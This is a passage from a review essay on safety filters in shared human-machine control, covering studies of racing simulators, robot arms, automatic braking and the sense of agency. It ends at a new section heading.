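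A margin that is too wide blocks useful actions. In *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2018) mention powered wheelchairs whose strict obstacle avoidance stops users from getting close to a wall. This protection leaves someone who wants to reach a light switch worse off, and the mathematics enforces an overly wide margin just as strictly as a sensible one.

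The designer must also decide what to assume about other people's behavior. A filter designed for the worst move every opponent could make would rule out side-by-side racing, because another car could always swerve. Oh and colleagues therefore did not treat opponents as hostile, and they accept that they cannot guarantee that cars won't collide. This seems right for a race, where overtaking is the point. On a public road, a designer might reasonably give up some overtaking for more protection.

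Staying close to the command can conflict with safety as well. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that making the smallest corrections left a robot's load hovering near the edge of the danger zone. This left considerably more hazard than backing away did, and the robot did not complete measurably more tasks. The result weakens the assumption that the smallest change is always best, although no person was controlling this robot, and an operator might resent an arm that retreats.

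### Commands and intentions

A filter measures how far its output is from the user's command, but users care about what they were trying to do. If a driver stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake, the closest safe command keeps the car moving as fast as the limit allows, even though full braking would be much closer to what the driver intended.

Choosing how to measure the distance also involves judgement. Oh and colleagues put steering, throttle and brake on the same scale from −1 to 1, so a given fraction of the wheel's range counts as much as the same fraction of a pedal's. A driver who is overtaking may mind a small tug on the wheel far more than a touch of the brakes. Chaubey and colleagues' method includes weights that could reflect this, but whoever sets them has to know which changes the user minds.

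The problem would be worse in conversation. *Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to chatbots and gives the example of a filter that edits a reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. That edit is tiny and probably welcome, but an equally small one, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Kalinowska and colleagues measure something closer to the user's intention. In their task, the user swings a pendulum upright and balances it, and the filter calculates whether each action will help over a short period ahead. It accepts any action that does, even one that the machine's own controller would not have chosen. In simulation, it rejected almost nothing from a skilled user and about half of a stream of random inputs. The filter lets users follow their own strategy, but only because the goal is known.

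When the goal is unknown, the machine has to guess it. Chaubey and colleagues report that users often feel a loss of control when such a system enforces a strategy it has inferred. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that blending the user's command with the machine's can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the user steers left around a post and the machine steers right, the average goes straight into it. They therefore apply the safety limit after blending. Staying close to the user's command is a crude way to respect their intention, but it doesn't require the machine to know where the user is going.

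## Laboratory experiments on how automation changes the sense of agency

A safety filter can calculate how far it has moved a user's command, but the user doesn't have that figure and has to judge from what happens whether they are still in control. According to the leading account, the *comparator model*, the brain does this by predicting what the person will see and feel as a result of each command it sends to the muscles. The person feels that they caused the result if the prediction comes true, and that feeling weakens if it doesn't.

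Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that the model explains people's sense of controlling their own bodies better than their sense of controlling machines. A driver can seldom predict exactly how a car will move while an assistance system is also steering it. People can still feel strongly in control when they reach their goal, even if the movements on the way there surprised them. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) add in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that part of the feeling of control arises before the action, from how easily the person chooses between the options.

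A guardrail can make these cues conflict. If a filter corrects a driver's steering, the car doesn't move as the driver predicted, which should weaken the sense of agency, but it also stays on the track, which should strengthen it. The theory doesn't specify how much each cue counts, so researchers have to measure it.

### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest method is to ask people how much control they felt. This can be done after any task, but people may report what they think they should have felt. Wen and colleagues warn that participants who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

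Intentional binding measures the sense of agency indirectly, through people's perception of time. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes the original method. The participant watches a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a button whenever they like, and hears a beep a quarter of a second later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the button or, in other trials, when they heard the beep. The experimenter compares these reports with those from trials in which the press caused no beep or the beep came without a press.

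In Coyle and colleagues' own test, with 18 people, causing a beep by pressing a button made the press seem about 7 milliseconds (ms) later and the beep about 36 ms earlier, so the interval between them seemed 43 ms shorter. When participants tapped their own arm instead, the interval seemed 109 ms shorter.

People can't watch a clock while steering something on a screen, so experiments on automation usually rely on *interval estimation*. The participant acts, something happens after a delay, and the participant estimates the delay. If the delay was 400 ms and the participant answers 350, the error is −50 ms. The experimenter averages the errors over many trials and takes a lower average as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues consider this method less robust than the clock method. It is better for comparing conditions than for measuring how much binding occurs in a single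 condition.

### An autopilot that takes over step by step

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied both measures to a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, with no particular expertise in flying, watched their aircraft follow a planned route. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the computer marked it with a red circle, and either the participant or the computer had to change course.

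At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also entered it, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while participants watched. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, showing whether the change had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

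Each increase in automation reduced the sense of agency on both measures, making the delay seem longer and lowering the ratings. The level of automation accounted for about 69 percent of the variation in the time estimates and 79 percent of the variation in the ratings, excluding differences between people and the effects of other factors. Within each person, longer time estimates also tended to go with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84.

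At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button and judged the same interval, so the differences between those levels must come from what participants did before pressing it. If a guardrail only asks people to approve the computer's finished plan, they keep some actual control because they can refuse it, but they seem to feel less responsible for the result than someone who worked out the plan.

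The comparison with full automation is harder to interpret, because in that condition a light and a sound marked the start of the interval instead of the participant's own press. Automation also made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because each person contributed only four pairs of values. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate closely over so few pairs, whether or not they measure the same feeling.

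### A cursor that drifts towards the target

Coyle and colleagues studied a computer that helps within a single movement, which is closer to what a safety filter does. Twenty-four people used a mouse to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to a left or right target of their choice. A program pulled the cursor towards the nearest target. Hitting the target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and participants estimated the delay.

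| Assistance | What the program did | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | Pulled weakly while the mouse was moving | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | Pulled more strongly while the mouse was moving | +9.9 ms |
| High | Took the cursor to the target even if the mouse stopped | +4.5 ms |

Mild assistance made almost no difference to the sense of agency, which dropped when assistance increased from mild to medium. No other step between neighbouring levels was statistically significant, although the researchers had expected a gradual decline. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild assistance. Knowing of this other cause did not weaken their feeling of being the source of the action on this measure, although Wegner's account predicts that it would.

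One experiment is not enough support for the threshold. The overall difference between the four levels only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the drop of 26 ms was small compared with the standard deviations of 71 to 86 ms. The researchers also designed the task so that the computer would almost never misidentify the person's intended target, whereas a guardrail matters most when it opposes what the person is trying to do. Coyle and colleagues left to future work the question of what happens to the sense of agency when a computer misreads the user's intention.

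A later experiment by Ueda and colleagues also found a threshold, although a much higher one. According to Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian's *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023), people felt more in control as low and medium levels of automation improved their performance. Above 90 percent automation, their performance kept improving but their sense of agency fell, apparently because they could no longer credit themselves with the success.

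This fits the idea that people judge their control partly by results. It also suggests that the steady decline Berberian and colleagues found does not occur with every kind of automation. Their autopilot took over the decision first, while the pulling cursor always let the user choose the target. No experiment here compares the two kinds of help directly, but a designer who has to automate part of a task would probably do better to start with the execution.

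### Reliability, workload and choice

Vantrepotte and colleagues varied how often the computer was right. They analysed data from 34 participants, who judged the direction of a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In some trials the participants chose the arrow, and in others they had to press the one the computer had chosen. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay. In half the trials, the computer displayed its confidence in each answer.

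Binding was strongest with the least reliable computer. Participants underestimated the delay by 159 ms on average, compared with 127 ms with the most reliable one. The researchers think people put more effort into a task when they can't trust the computer, and that binding reflects this effort. Reliability had this effect only when the computer displayed its confidence, which may have helped participants judge how much effort they needed.

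A designer who tried to maximise binding would therefore build a bad assistant. Participants rated the most reliable computer 67 for usefulness and the least reliable 45. When the computer did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if it imposed the choice (156 ms) than if participants chose freely (121 ms). It seems unlikely that participants felt more in control of a choice the computer had made, but the researchers deliberately didn't ask about control because they worried that the answers would influence the usefulness ratings.

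In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) studied workload with 180 participants. One group pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, a second pressed it when the computer prompted them, and for a third the computer produced the tone itself. The average errors were −29, +31 and +84 ms respectively, so a prompt seemed to weaken the sense of agency even when participants still pressed the key themselves.

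Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The extra letters affected only the group that received prompts, whose average error rose from 2 to 61 ms. This is a concern for warnings, which often come when the user is already busy. Someone who obeys a warning while thinking about something else may hardly feel that the response was their own.

Zanatto and colleagues also recommend that a system prompt its user about two seconds before the user has to act. Their experiment doesn't support such a specific rule, because they did not vary how early the prompt came. They varied the delay between the key press and the tone, from 1.25 to 2.25 seconds, and found binding in the prompted group only at the longer delays and with few letters to remember.

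The number of options also affects the sense of agency, at least on some measures. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number, and weakest with only one. This is a point against hard limits, since they remove options. But the experiment did not distinguish between losing an option that people wanted and losing one they would never have used, such as running a microwave oven with its door open.

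Before the ghost game, Didion and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which participants made a square move on the screen. In one condition they chose among four directions, and in the other the computer picked one at random. Among the 35 participants with usable data, time estimates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the experiment showed no effect of choice on binding. The later game also showed no such effect, although choice did affect people's judgements.

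### Partners that can step in

In some recent experiments, researchers tell participants that they are working with an artificial partner. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used a task that closely resembles a last-resort filter. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if it turned red they lost the most. In some blocks they worked alone. In others, a partner called Bobby could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stepped in on 30 percent of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80 percent of its maximum size.

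The researchers analysed only the trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. Participants still felt less in control in these trials when Bobby could have acted. On a scale from 1 to 100, their average rating fell from 69 to 63 in the first experiment, with 123 people, and from 72 to 62 in the second, with 102. When Bobby only watched, the rating stayed at about 70.

So a backstop may reduce users' sense of control even when it does nothing. The reduction was modest, and it may be smaller in practice, because Bobby stepped in often enough for participants to wonder each time whether to leave the job to it, whereas a good emergency brake acts rarely. The result is still a reason not to judge a filter only by how seldom it intervenes, as engineers do when they call one "least restrictive".

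The time estimates showed the opposite, with slightly stronger binding in both experiments when Bobby could act than when participants worked alone. The statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for the ratings, but it does not suggest that the two measures detected the same loss of agency.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had participants move a cursor to a virtual button with a motorised arm. When they shared control, the cursor continuously followed the average of their position and that of a partner, either another person or a computer, and they felt the arm pull whenever the two positions diverged. Binding did not differ significantly between working alone, with a computer and with a person. The three conditions always came in the same order, so practice may have hidden a difference. But if binding measured how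 much of the control a person has, sharing control equally should have changed it visibly.

Research on generative AI relies more on ratings. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) built an assistant that shows its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. A user who asks for a picture of a cat's party can see that the assistant has added a patio, remove it, and answer the assistant's questions about anything the request left unclear. Eight people from the researchers' own institution used it for half an hour. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant an increase, they rated their sense of agency at 4.1 on average. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools.

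The study had few participants, all of them colleagues, and no comparison group, so it justifies running a proper trial and little more. The average rating for authorship, meaning people's willingness to claim the work as theirs, was 2.8, slightly below "no change". The complaints may be more informative than the averages. One participant had chosen between the program's suggestions at every step and by the end no longer knew whether the result was what they had wanted. Having more options does not seem to help much if the program generates all of them.

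### Doubts about binding

Kong's point that binding may reflect causality as well as intention could explain these conflicting results. Woolford and Suzuki describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people watched a replica of their own arm press a button while they did nothing. The time between the press and the tone still seemed to shrink. Woolford and Suzuki also cite studies that found binding grows with the probability that one event caused the other.

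*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports that participants rated their agency higher for active movements than for passive ones, whatever the delay before the outcome. Binding followed this pattern only at 200 ms. At 400 ms there was no significant difference, and at 600 ms passive movements produced more binding than active ones. This result fits poorly with the standard view that binding tracks the sense of agency.

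Defenders of the measure reply that it still works if the conditions differ only in agency and not in causality. Le and colleagues accept this, while acknowledging the debate. That standard casts doubt on comparisons between a person's key press and an event that the computer started, including those involving the top level of Berberian and colleagues' autopilot or Zanatto and colleagues' third group. Comparisons among the first three autopilot levels are less doubtful, because the participant's press started the interval in all of them. But participants had less to do and think about as automation increased, and Vantrepotte and colleagues' results suggest that effort alone can change the estimates.

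In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a difference in binding matters to users. They first repeated Coyle and colleagues' clock experiment with 21 people and again found more binding for taps on the arm (96 ms) than for a button (54 ms). Binding for a laptop's touchpad was 41 ms. They then had 42 people play a simple shooting game with each of the three devices and answer questions about it.

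Players felt more in control with arm taps than with the touchpad on all three questions about control, as expected from the binding results. Those results also suggested that arm taps would do better than the button, but ratings did not differ significantly on two of the questions, and the button did better on the third. Players had also hit more targets with the button, 96 percent against 92, and those who hit more tended to give higher ratings on that third question. A few extra hits may have mattered more to them than whatever binding measures. The researchers did not measure binding in the people who played the game, so they could not check whether binding and ratings were related in individuals. They conclude that neither kind of measure is enough by itself.

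For guardrails, asking people directly how much control they feel seems to be a better guide than binding, despite the biases in their answers. In these experiments, ratings of control fell when the computer took over decisions or could step in, and rose when people could choose, as one would expect. Binding sometimes changed in the same direction as the ratings and sometimes in the opposite direction. This inconsistency also weakens the case for Coyle and colleagues' threshold, which rests on time estimates alone. Tests of a guardrail should also record how well people perform with it, since a guardrail that helps people succeed may make them feel more in control for that reason.

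### Short tasks with little at stake

Laboratory experiments are good at showing which features of a machine change the feeling of control, because the experimenter can alter one feature and keep the rest of the task the same. However, the tasks are brief and the stakes are low. Coyle and colleagues' pointing experiment took about 50 minutes, and participants in Le and colleagues' experiment could lose points but could not get hurt.

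Participants in the timing experiments also could not switch the assistance off, so the results can't show whether a ten-point drop in felt control would lead anyone to disable a protection, as many drivers did with the ignition interlock. The results also can't show whether people would get used to the protection and stop noticing it. The forced choices in Vantrepotte and colleagues' experiment come closest to a hard limit, but they imposed an answer to a puzzle and did not stop anyone from doing something they badly wanted to do.

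*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed 22 adults who chatted for a month with Day, an AI companion the researchers had built. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed the goal Day had pursued in each conversation. They concluded that control had shifted from turn to turn, as participants set boundaries and the chatbot steered the conversation. A single rating at the end of a session would miss such shifts, but interviews can't show which feature of the chatbot caused them.

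## Simulator and robot studies of protective assistance

Most of the laboratory tasks gave people little chance to make mistakes. In driving simulator and robot arm studies, people can drive off the track or hit a shelf with the gripper, and the machine can try to prevent this. The computer also records both the user's command and the command it carries out, so researchers can compare how much it changed the command with how much control the user felt.

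### Two filters on a racetrack

Oh and colleagues tested their racing filter on 83 people from their university. Each drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda, using a real steering wheel and pedals. The typical participant had driven a car but never raced. Twenty-nine drove with the human-centred filter, which makes small, gradual corrections, 29 with the last-resort filter, which takes over late, and 25 with no filter.

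Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter (one group had none), and another five minutes without help. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all three groups that they might receive help from an AI. This kept expectations equal, but it may have made the group without a filter feel less in control, since Le and colleagues' participants felt less in control whenever a partner could have stepped in. The filters may therefore look slightly better in this comparison than they would in a comparison with ordinary driving.

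The human-centred filter intervened 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter. But it changed the driver's inputs less on average, by 0.184 compared with 0.305. These averages appear to include the time when the filters did nothing. If so, a typical intervention by the last-resort filter was about two and a half times as large as one by the human-centred filter.

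After each session, drivers rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they had felt in control of the vehicle throughout the race, and that it sometimes hadn't done what they wanted. Drivers with the human-centred filter reported significantly more control than those with the last-resort filter, whose ratings fell from the first session to the second. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings, but these were not significantly higher than the human-centred group's.

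The paper concludes that the human-centred filter does not compromise human agency, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that. With groups of 29 and 25, a standard test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss in the sense of control. To show that the groups were practically equal, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest loss that would not matter, then show that the real loss was smaller.

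The second statement also makes the comparison less clear, because an inexperienced driver who brakes too late and slides off the track could well agree that the car wasn't doing what they wanted. A filter that prevents slides might improve this rating even while it takes away some of the driver's control over steering.

The comparison between the two filters is more convincing because both used the same estimate of danger and showed each change with arrows on the screen.

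Both filters did well on safety. Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. They did slightly better than the last-resort group, but the difference was not significant. Collisions with the Mazda did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suspect that they undercounted collisions among unassisted drivers, who often overtook too fast and left the track instead.

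Satisfaction was significantly higher with the human-centred filter than with the last-resort filter or no filter. Drivers with the human-centred filter gave only the second-highest ratings for control, so they were probably more satisfied because they crashed less. All drivers also rated the AI assistant, including those without one, who had to imagine it. The human-centred filter scored significantly higher than this imaginary assistant on trust and competence, but the last-resort filter did not. Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than the imaginary assistant, but this finding is weak because answers to the two statements about predictability hardly agreed with each other.

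### Braking before the driver can

In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) studied assistance that does what the driver is about to do anyway. Nineteen young men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. Another car overtook them, cut in 30 metres ahead and instantly slowed to 46.8 km/h or, in the riskier version, 28.8 km/h. Oncoming traffic ruled out swerving, so the drivers had to brake. In half of the 40 trials, their car began braking by itself 100 ms after the hazard appeared, whereas people in pilot tests had needed about 700 ms to reach the pedal.

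The researchers did not tell the drivers that this assistance existed. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the car's speed. The average ratings were above 5.1 in every condition, and assistance made no measurable difference (p = 0.888). Drivers rated their own driving higher in the assisted trials, so they noticed the improvement and apparently credited themselves. They also held a steadier speed afterwards, but not a significantly steadier distance from the car in front.

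The timing may help explain this. The car braked at about 5 m/s², so it took about 1.7 seconds to slow from 60 to 28.8 km/h. A driver's foot would typically have reached the pedal while the car was still slowing, and the driver would then have seen the result they expected. This fits Wegner's account of when people feel they caused something, since these drivers had already decided to brake and had little reason to suspect that the car was braking too.

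In a real car, drivers would have felt the car slow down more than half a second before they touched the brake, but the simulator didn't move. The sample was also small. The researchers chose its size to detect a drop as large as one they had found in an earlier study of driving automation, so they could have missed a smaller one. They deliberately left out assistance that opposed the driver, so they tested only the most favourable case.

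### Sharing a goal with a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, also gave the person and the machine the same goal, but found that people felt clearly less in control. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The robot calculated the straight line to the can, and the software blended that direction with the user's. The arm went where the user pointed when the robot's share was 0, and took the straight line whichever way the user pushed when it was 1. The user always set the speed, and the arm moved only while they were using the joystick.

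Participants tried the arm with the robot's share set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and rated statements such as whether the arm seemed to obey their will. Ratings fell as the robot's share rose, mostly in the middle of the range. They did not differ significantly between shares of 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1, but every other pair did.

Participants also felt more in control on attempts where the arm took a longer path (correlation 0.52), which the paper interprets as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But the robot's share influenced both the path and the ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that better performance itself makes people feel less in control. The longer path also added only a few centimetres of movement and did no harm in this task, so the result provides little evidence about a trade-off between felt control and safety.

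In a second part of the study, participants set the robot's share themselves with a dial. The average share was at or near 0.5 in just over half of 192 attempts and around 1 in about a fifth. People chose no help, the setting that made them feel most in control, in only 5 percent. The dial always started at 0.5, and people never moved it in two-thirds of the attempts, so the starting position may explain much of this pattern.

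People who need such an arm every day may choose differently. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full automation took significantly less effort but manual control had a higher average satisfaction score.

Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, tested the effect of the help's direction separately from its strength and timing. At the Technical University of Munich, 22 people used a handle to move a cursor to one of three targets. In one set of trials, a motor pushed the handle towards the correct target shortly after the movement began. In another, it pushed just as hard towards a wrong target, and in a third it didn't push at all. After each set, participants rated their agency, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 1.

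The average was 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with the correct push and 0.56 with the wrong one. The paper reports that participants felt stronger agency when the machine assisted them appropriately. That is true only in comparison with the wrong push, and even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The only clear difference was between the wrong push and no push. The correct push therefore seems to have reduced participants' felt control less than the wrong push did, but it did not raise it above the level they felt with no push.

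The conditions ranked differently on intentional binding. Participants estimated how far the cursor lagged behind the handle, and they underestimated the delay by 78 ms with the correct push, 56 ms with no push and 47 ms with the wrong push. Suitable help scored higher than no help, but the type of push had no significant overall effect. Given the doubts about binding, the ratings are the better guide.

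### Steering around obstacles

Chaubey and colleagues had 66 people try their controller, which changes the user's input only when safety requires it. Participants used a joystick to steer a circle through an on-screen maze to a series of goals. The circle had momentum, so it was slow to start and stop. Everyone did the task with and without the controller, some starting with it and others without.

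No participant hit an obstacle when the controller was assisting. Assisted participants also reported less effort and frustration, and they finished faster, even though the comparison excluded the time unassisted participants lost to collisions. They agreed significantly more with the study's only statement about control, "The agent accurately followed my actions."

That answer is odd if taken literally, because only the controller made the circle depart from the user's commands. Participants were probably judging whether the circle went where they meant it to go, and without the controller, a collision sent it back to the last goal or to the start. The result is encouraging, but a single statement can't show whether participants thought the circle followed their commands or achieved what they wanted.

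One participant said they took a shorter, more aggressive route with the controller because it would prevent collisions. That was reasonable in the simulator, where the controller's equations were exactly right. On a machine that the equations described inaccurately, bolder use would offset some of the safety the controller adds. The researchers also tested the controller on a real robot arm in five trials that involved guiding a 19 mm peg through 32 mm passages. The controller kept the peg clear of the walls, but the researchers did not report how the operator felt about it.

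Guler and colleagues compared six ways of controlling a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. Ten people moved three cubes into a basket among obstacles. In half the versions, the software blended the user's command with the robot's, giving the robot a smaller share when the two disagreed. Each version also either ignored the obstacles, discouraged the arm from approaching them, or applied a barrier-based limit after any blending.

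Blending with the barrier-based limit had the best combined rating for workload, control, assistance and safety, followed by the version with no assistance. Participants' rankings were similarly split, with one group preferring no assistance and another preferring the blend with the limit. The paper's abstract reports higher perceived safety and trust, but no two versions differed significantly in their combined ratings, so these are only trends. The split deserves a larger study because, if it is real, an average rating describes neither group.

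### Performance after the help stops

Protection can also change how well people manage without it. In the racing study, both groups with a filter drove their fastest laps with it and then slowed down in the last session, while the group without a filter kept improving. None of these differences was significant. Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have relied too heavily on the filters. The drivers with filters also had ten minutes less practice driving without help, which could produce the same pattern.

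Chaubey and colleagues found that people who started with the controller took longer when they later did the maze without it. Practice should have made them faster, so this is better evidence of reliance. It could also mean that they became cautious once they knew nothing would prevent a collision.

Reliance on a protection matters most when it misses a hazard. Wen and colleagues describe a simulator study by Fu and colleagues that compared three versions of an automatic emergency brake. Drivers with a version that missed half of the potential collisions stayed the most engaged and finished the course without crashing. With the two more sensitive versions, many drivers failed to react in time to a hazard that the system had not detected. Making a brake unreliable to keep drivers alert would be perverse, but a test that counts only the collisions a brake prevents leaves out these failures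 to react.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Assistance clearly reduced users' sense of control in some of these studies and had little or no measurable effect on it in others. Four differences might explain this: whether the machine's action matched the user's intention, how much it changed the user's command, when it acted, and whether the user noticed.

| Assistance | Relation to the user's intention | Did users know about it? | Felt control compared with no help |
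|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred racing filter | Stayed close to the driver's input | Yes, from arrows on the screen | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Last-resort racing filter | Disregarded the driver's input | Yes, from arrows on the screen | Lowest of the three groups |
| Automatic braking | Did what the driver was about to do | The researchers did not tell them | No measurable difference |
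| Robot arm | Same target, often a different path | Yes, but not how much help they had | Lower as the robot's share rose |
| Push towards the correct target | Same target | They could feel the push | 0.68 against 0.76 |
| Push towards a wrong target | Different target | They could feel the push | 0.56 against 0.76 |
| Maze controller | Prevented collisions, left the route to the user | Yes | Higher, on one question |

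*Agreement with the user's intention* has the best support. Endo and colleagues varied it while keeping the strength and timing of the push the same, and the ratings changed in the expected direction. But a shared goal isn't enough. The robot arm was reaching for the same can as the user, and people still felt less in control when it chose the path. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm took, and larger angles went with lower ratings. This problem didn't arise in the braking study because only one action made sense. Agreement seems to protect people's sense of control when it covers how to do something as well as what to achieve.

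*The size of the change* fits the racing and robot-arm results, but not the braking study, in which the car went from no braking to firm braking before the driver's foot touched the pedal, and drivers reported no loss of control. The change was large relative to the driver's command at that moment, but much smaller relative to what the driver would command half a second later. The second comparison probably matters more to users. The robot-arm study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of agreement, because a user already pointing straight at the can would see no change in direction even if the robot's share was 1.

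None of these studies varied timing alone. The human-centred racing filter acted earlier than the last-resort filter but also more gently, so either difference could explain why drivers preferred it. Timing can't explain the Munich ratings, since both pushes came at the same point in the movement. Researchers could isolate timing in the braking task by keeping the braking equally strong and starting it at different moments, some before the driver's foot reaches the pedal and some after.

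*Whether the user notices* the help could explain the braking result, since drivers who don't know about it have no reason to give it credit. Repeating the study with drivers who knew about the assistance would show how much this mattered. Whether it is acceptable to assist people without telling them is a separate question. But noticing the help doesn't always lower ratings much. Participants in the Munich study could feel both pushes and rated them differently. In the robot-arm study, most people could not distinguish shares that differed by 0.1, but more than half could distinguish shares that differed by 0.2. They could therefore probably notice a share of 0.25, which did not significantly lower their ratings.

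The racing study gives little support to the idea that signalling each correction weakens the feeling of control. Drivers with the human-centred filter saw the arrows more of the time than drivers with the last-resort filter, yet felt more in control. But the researchers did not test either filter without the arrows, so the arrows may still have weakened that feeling somewhat.

Success at the task may matter as much as any of the four. Unassisted drivers left the racetrack and unassisted players hit the maze walls, and in both tasks gentle assistance kept users' sense of control close to the unassisted level or raised it. In the robot-arm and Munich tasks, people could usually reach the target by themselves, so the help benefited them less. If this pattern holds, a guardrail that acts only when the user is about to fail should reduce the sense of control less than assistance that steers all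 the time, although the last-resort filter shows that the guardrail would still have to act gently.

### Household robots that users program

Agreement is hard when the machine has to guess what the user wants, but users can avoid the guesswork by deciding in advance what the machine will do. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people how much agency they would expect to feel over four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a short video of a robot, read descriptions and rated each version from 1 to 5, but did not use a robot themselves.

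The researchers' statistical model predicted a rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user steers remotely, 2.5 for one that the user has taught, and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one running the manufacturer's program. It predicted about 1.4 for a robot steered by an outside professional, or 2.6 if the user trusted that person. The taught robot and the fully autonomous one both act alone, so the one-point difference between their ratings suggests that people care about who decided what the robot would do.

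The paper says that programming the robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency, but this wording is too strong for a rating below the middle of the scale and almost a point lower than for direct control. The description of the taught robot also included the option to take over with a controller if users were unsatisfied, so participants may have valued this override as much as the teaching. A designer would want to know which mattered more, because an override helps in situations the user didn't foresee, and a program written in advance may not.

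Participants also ranked the four robots for household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the autonomous one last. One participant wrote, "I only trust myself here." People generally wanted more involvement in tasks they thought were riskier, and more when a robot was helping than when a person was.

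This is a problem for guardrail designers, who tend to impose the strictest limits where the risk is highest. But the survey asked who should perform the task, not whether anything should prevent that person's mistakes. A parent who insists on steering the robot might still welcome an interlock that keeps it from opening the peanut butter, especially if the parent had set that limit. Yang and colleagues did not offer this combination of user steering and an interlock. The dial in Collier and colleagues' study came closest, but it let users choose how much the robot steered, not what the robot would prevent.

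## Experiments in which users feel a control they do not have

Players in the maze study felt that the circle followed their actions more accurately when a controller was altering their commands. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reports a similar effect from an earlier experiment in Tokyo, in which a program simply discarded commands. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a small square in a corner of the screen as fast as they could. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms, so it was easy to turn too far.

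In half of the 60 trials, the computer helped. Whenever the dot's direction was within 90 degrees of the direction to the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned the dot away. The students knew that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control, but the researchers did not tell them about the help. After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much control they felt they had over the dot.

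| Delay | Key presses ignored in helped trials | Time to reach the square | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter with help | Higher with help |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter with help | Higher with help |

Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect when the dot was heading for the square. The students seem to have judged their control largely, but not entirely, by how well they did. With help and a 400 ms delay, they performed about as well as they did with no help and a 100 ms delay, but they felt less in control.

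Wen and colleagues put the loss of actual control at about 42 percent, the average share of commands that the program ignored. But every student wanted the dot in the square, and the ignored commands were mistakes, so discarding them helped the students do what they intended. A student who wanted to steer the dot somewhere else would probably have noticed the program's interference within seconds.

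A lucky outcome can make people feel more in control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. A trial counted as a success only if the dot arrived while the target was white. Participants' steering was almost identical in successful and failed trials, yet they felt more in control after a success.

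### A flash with no function

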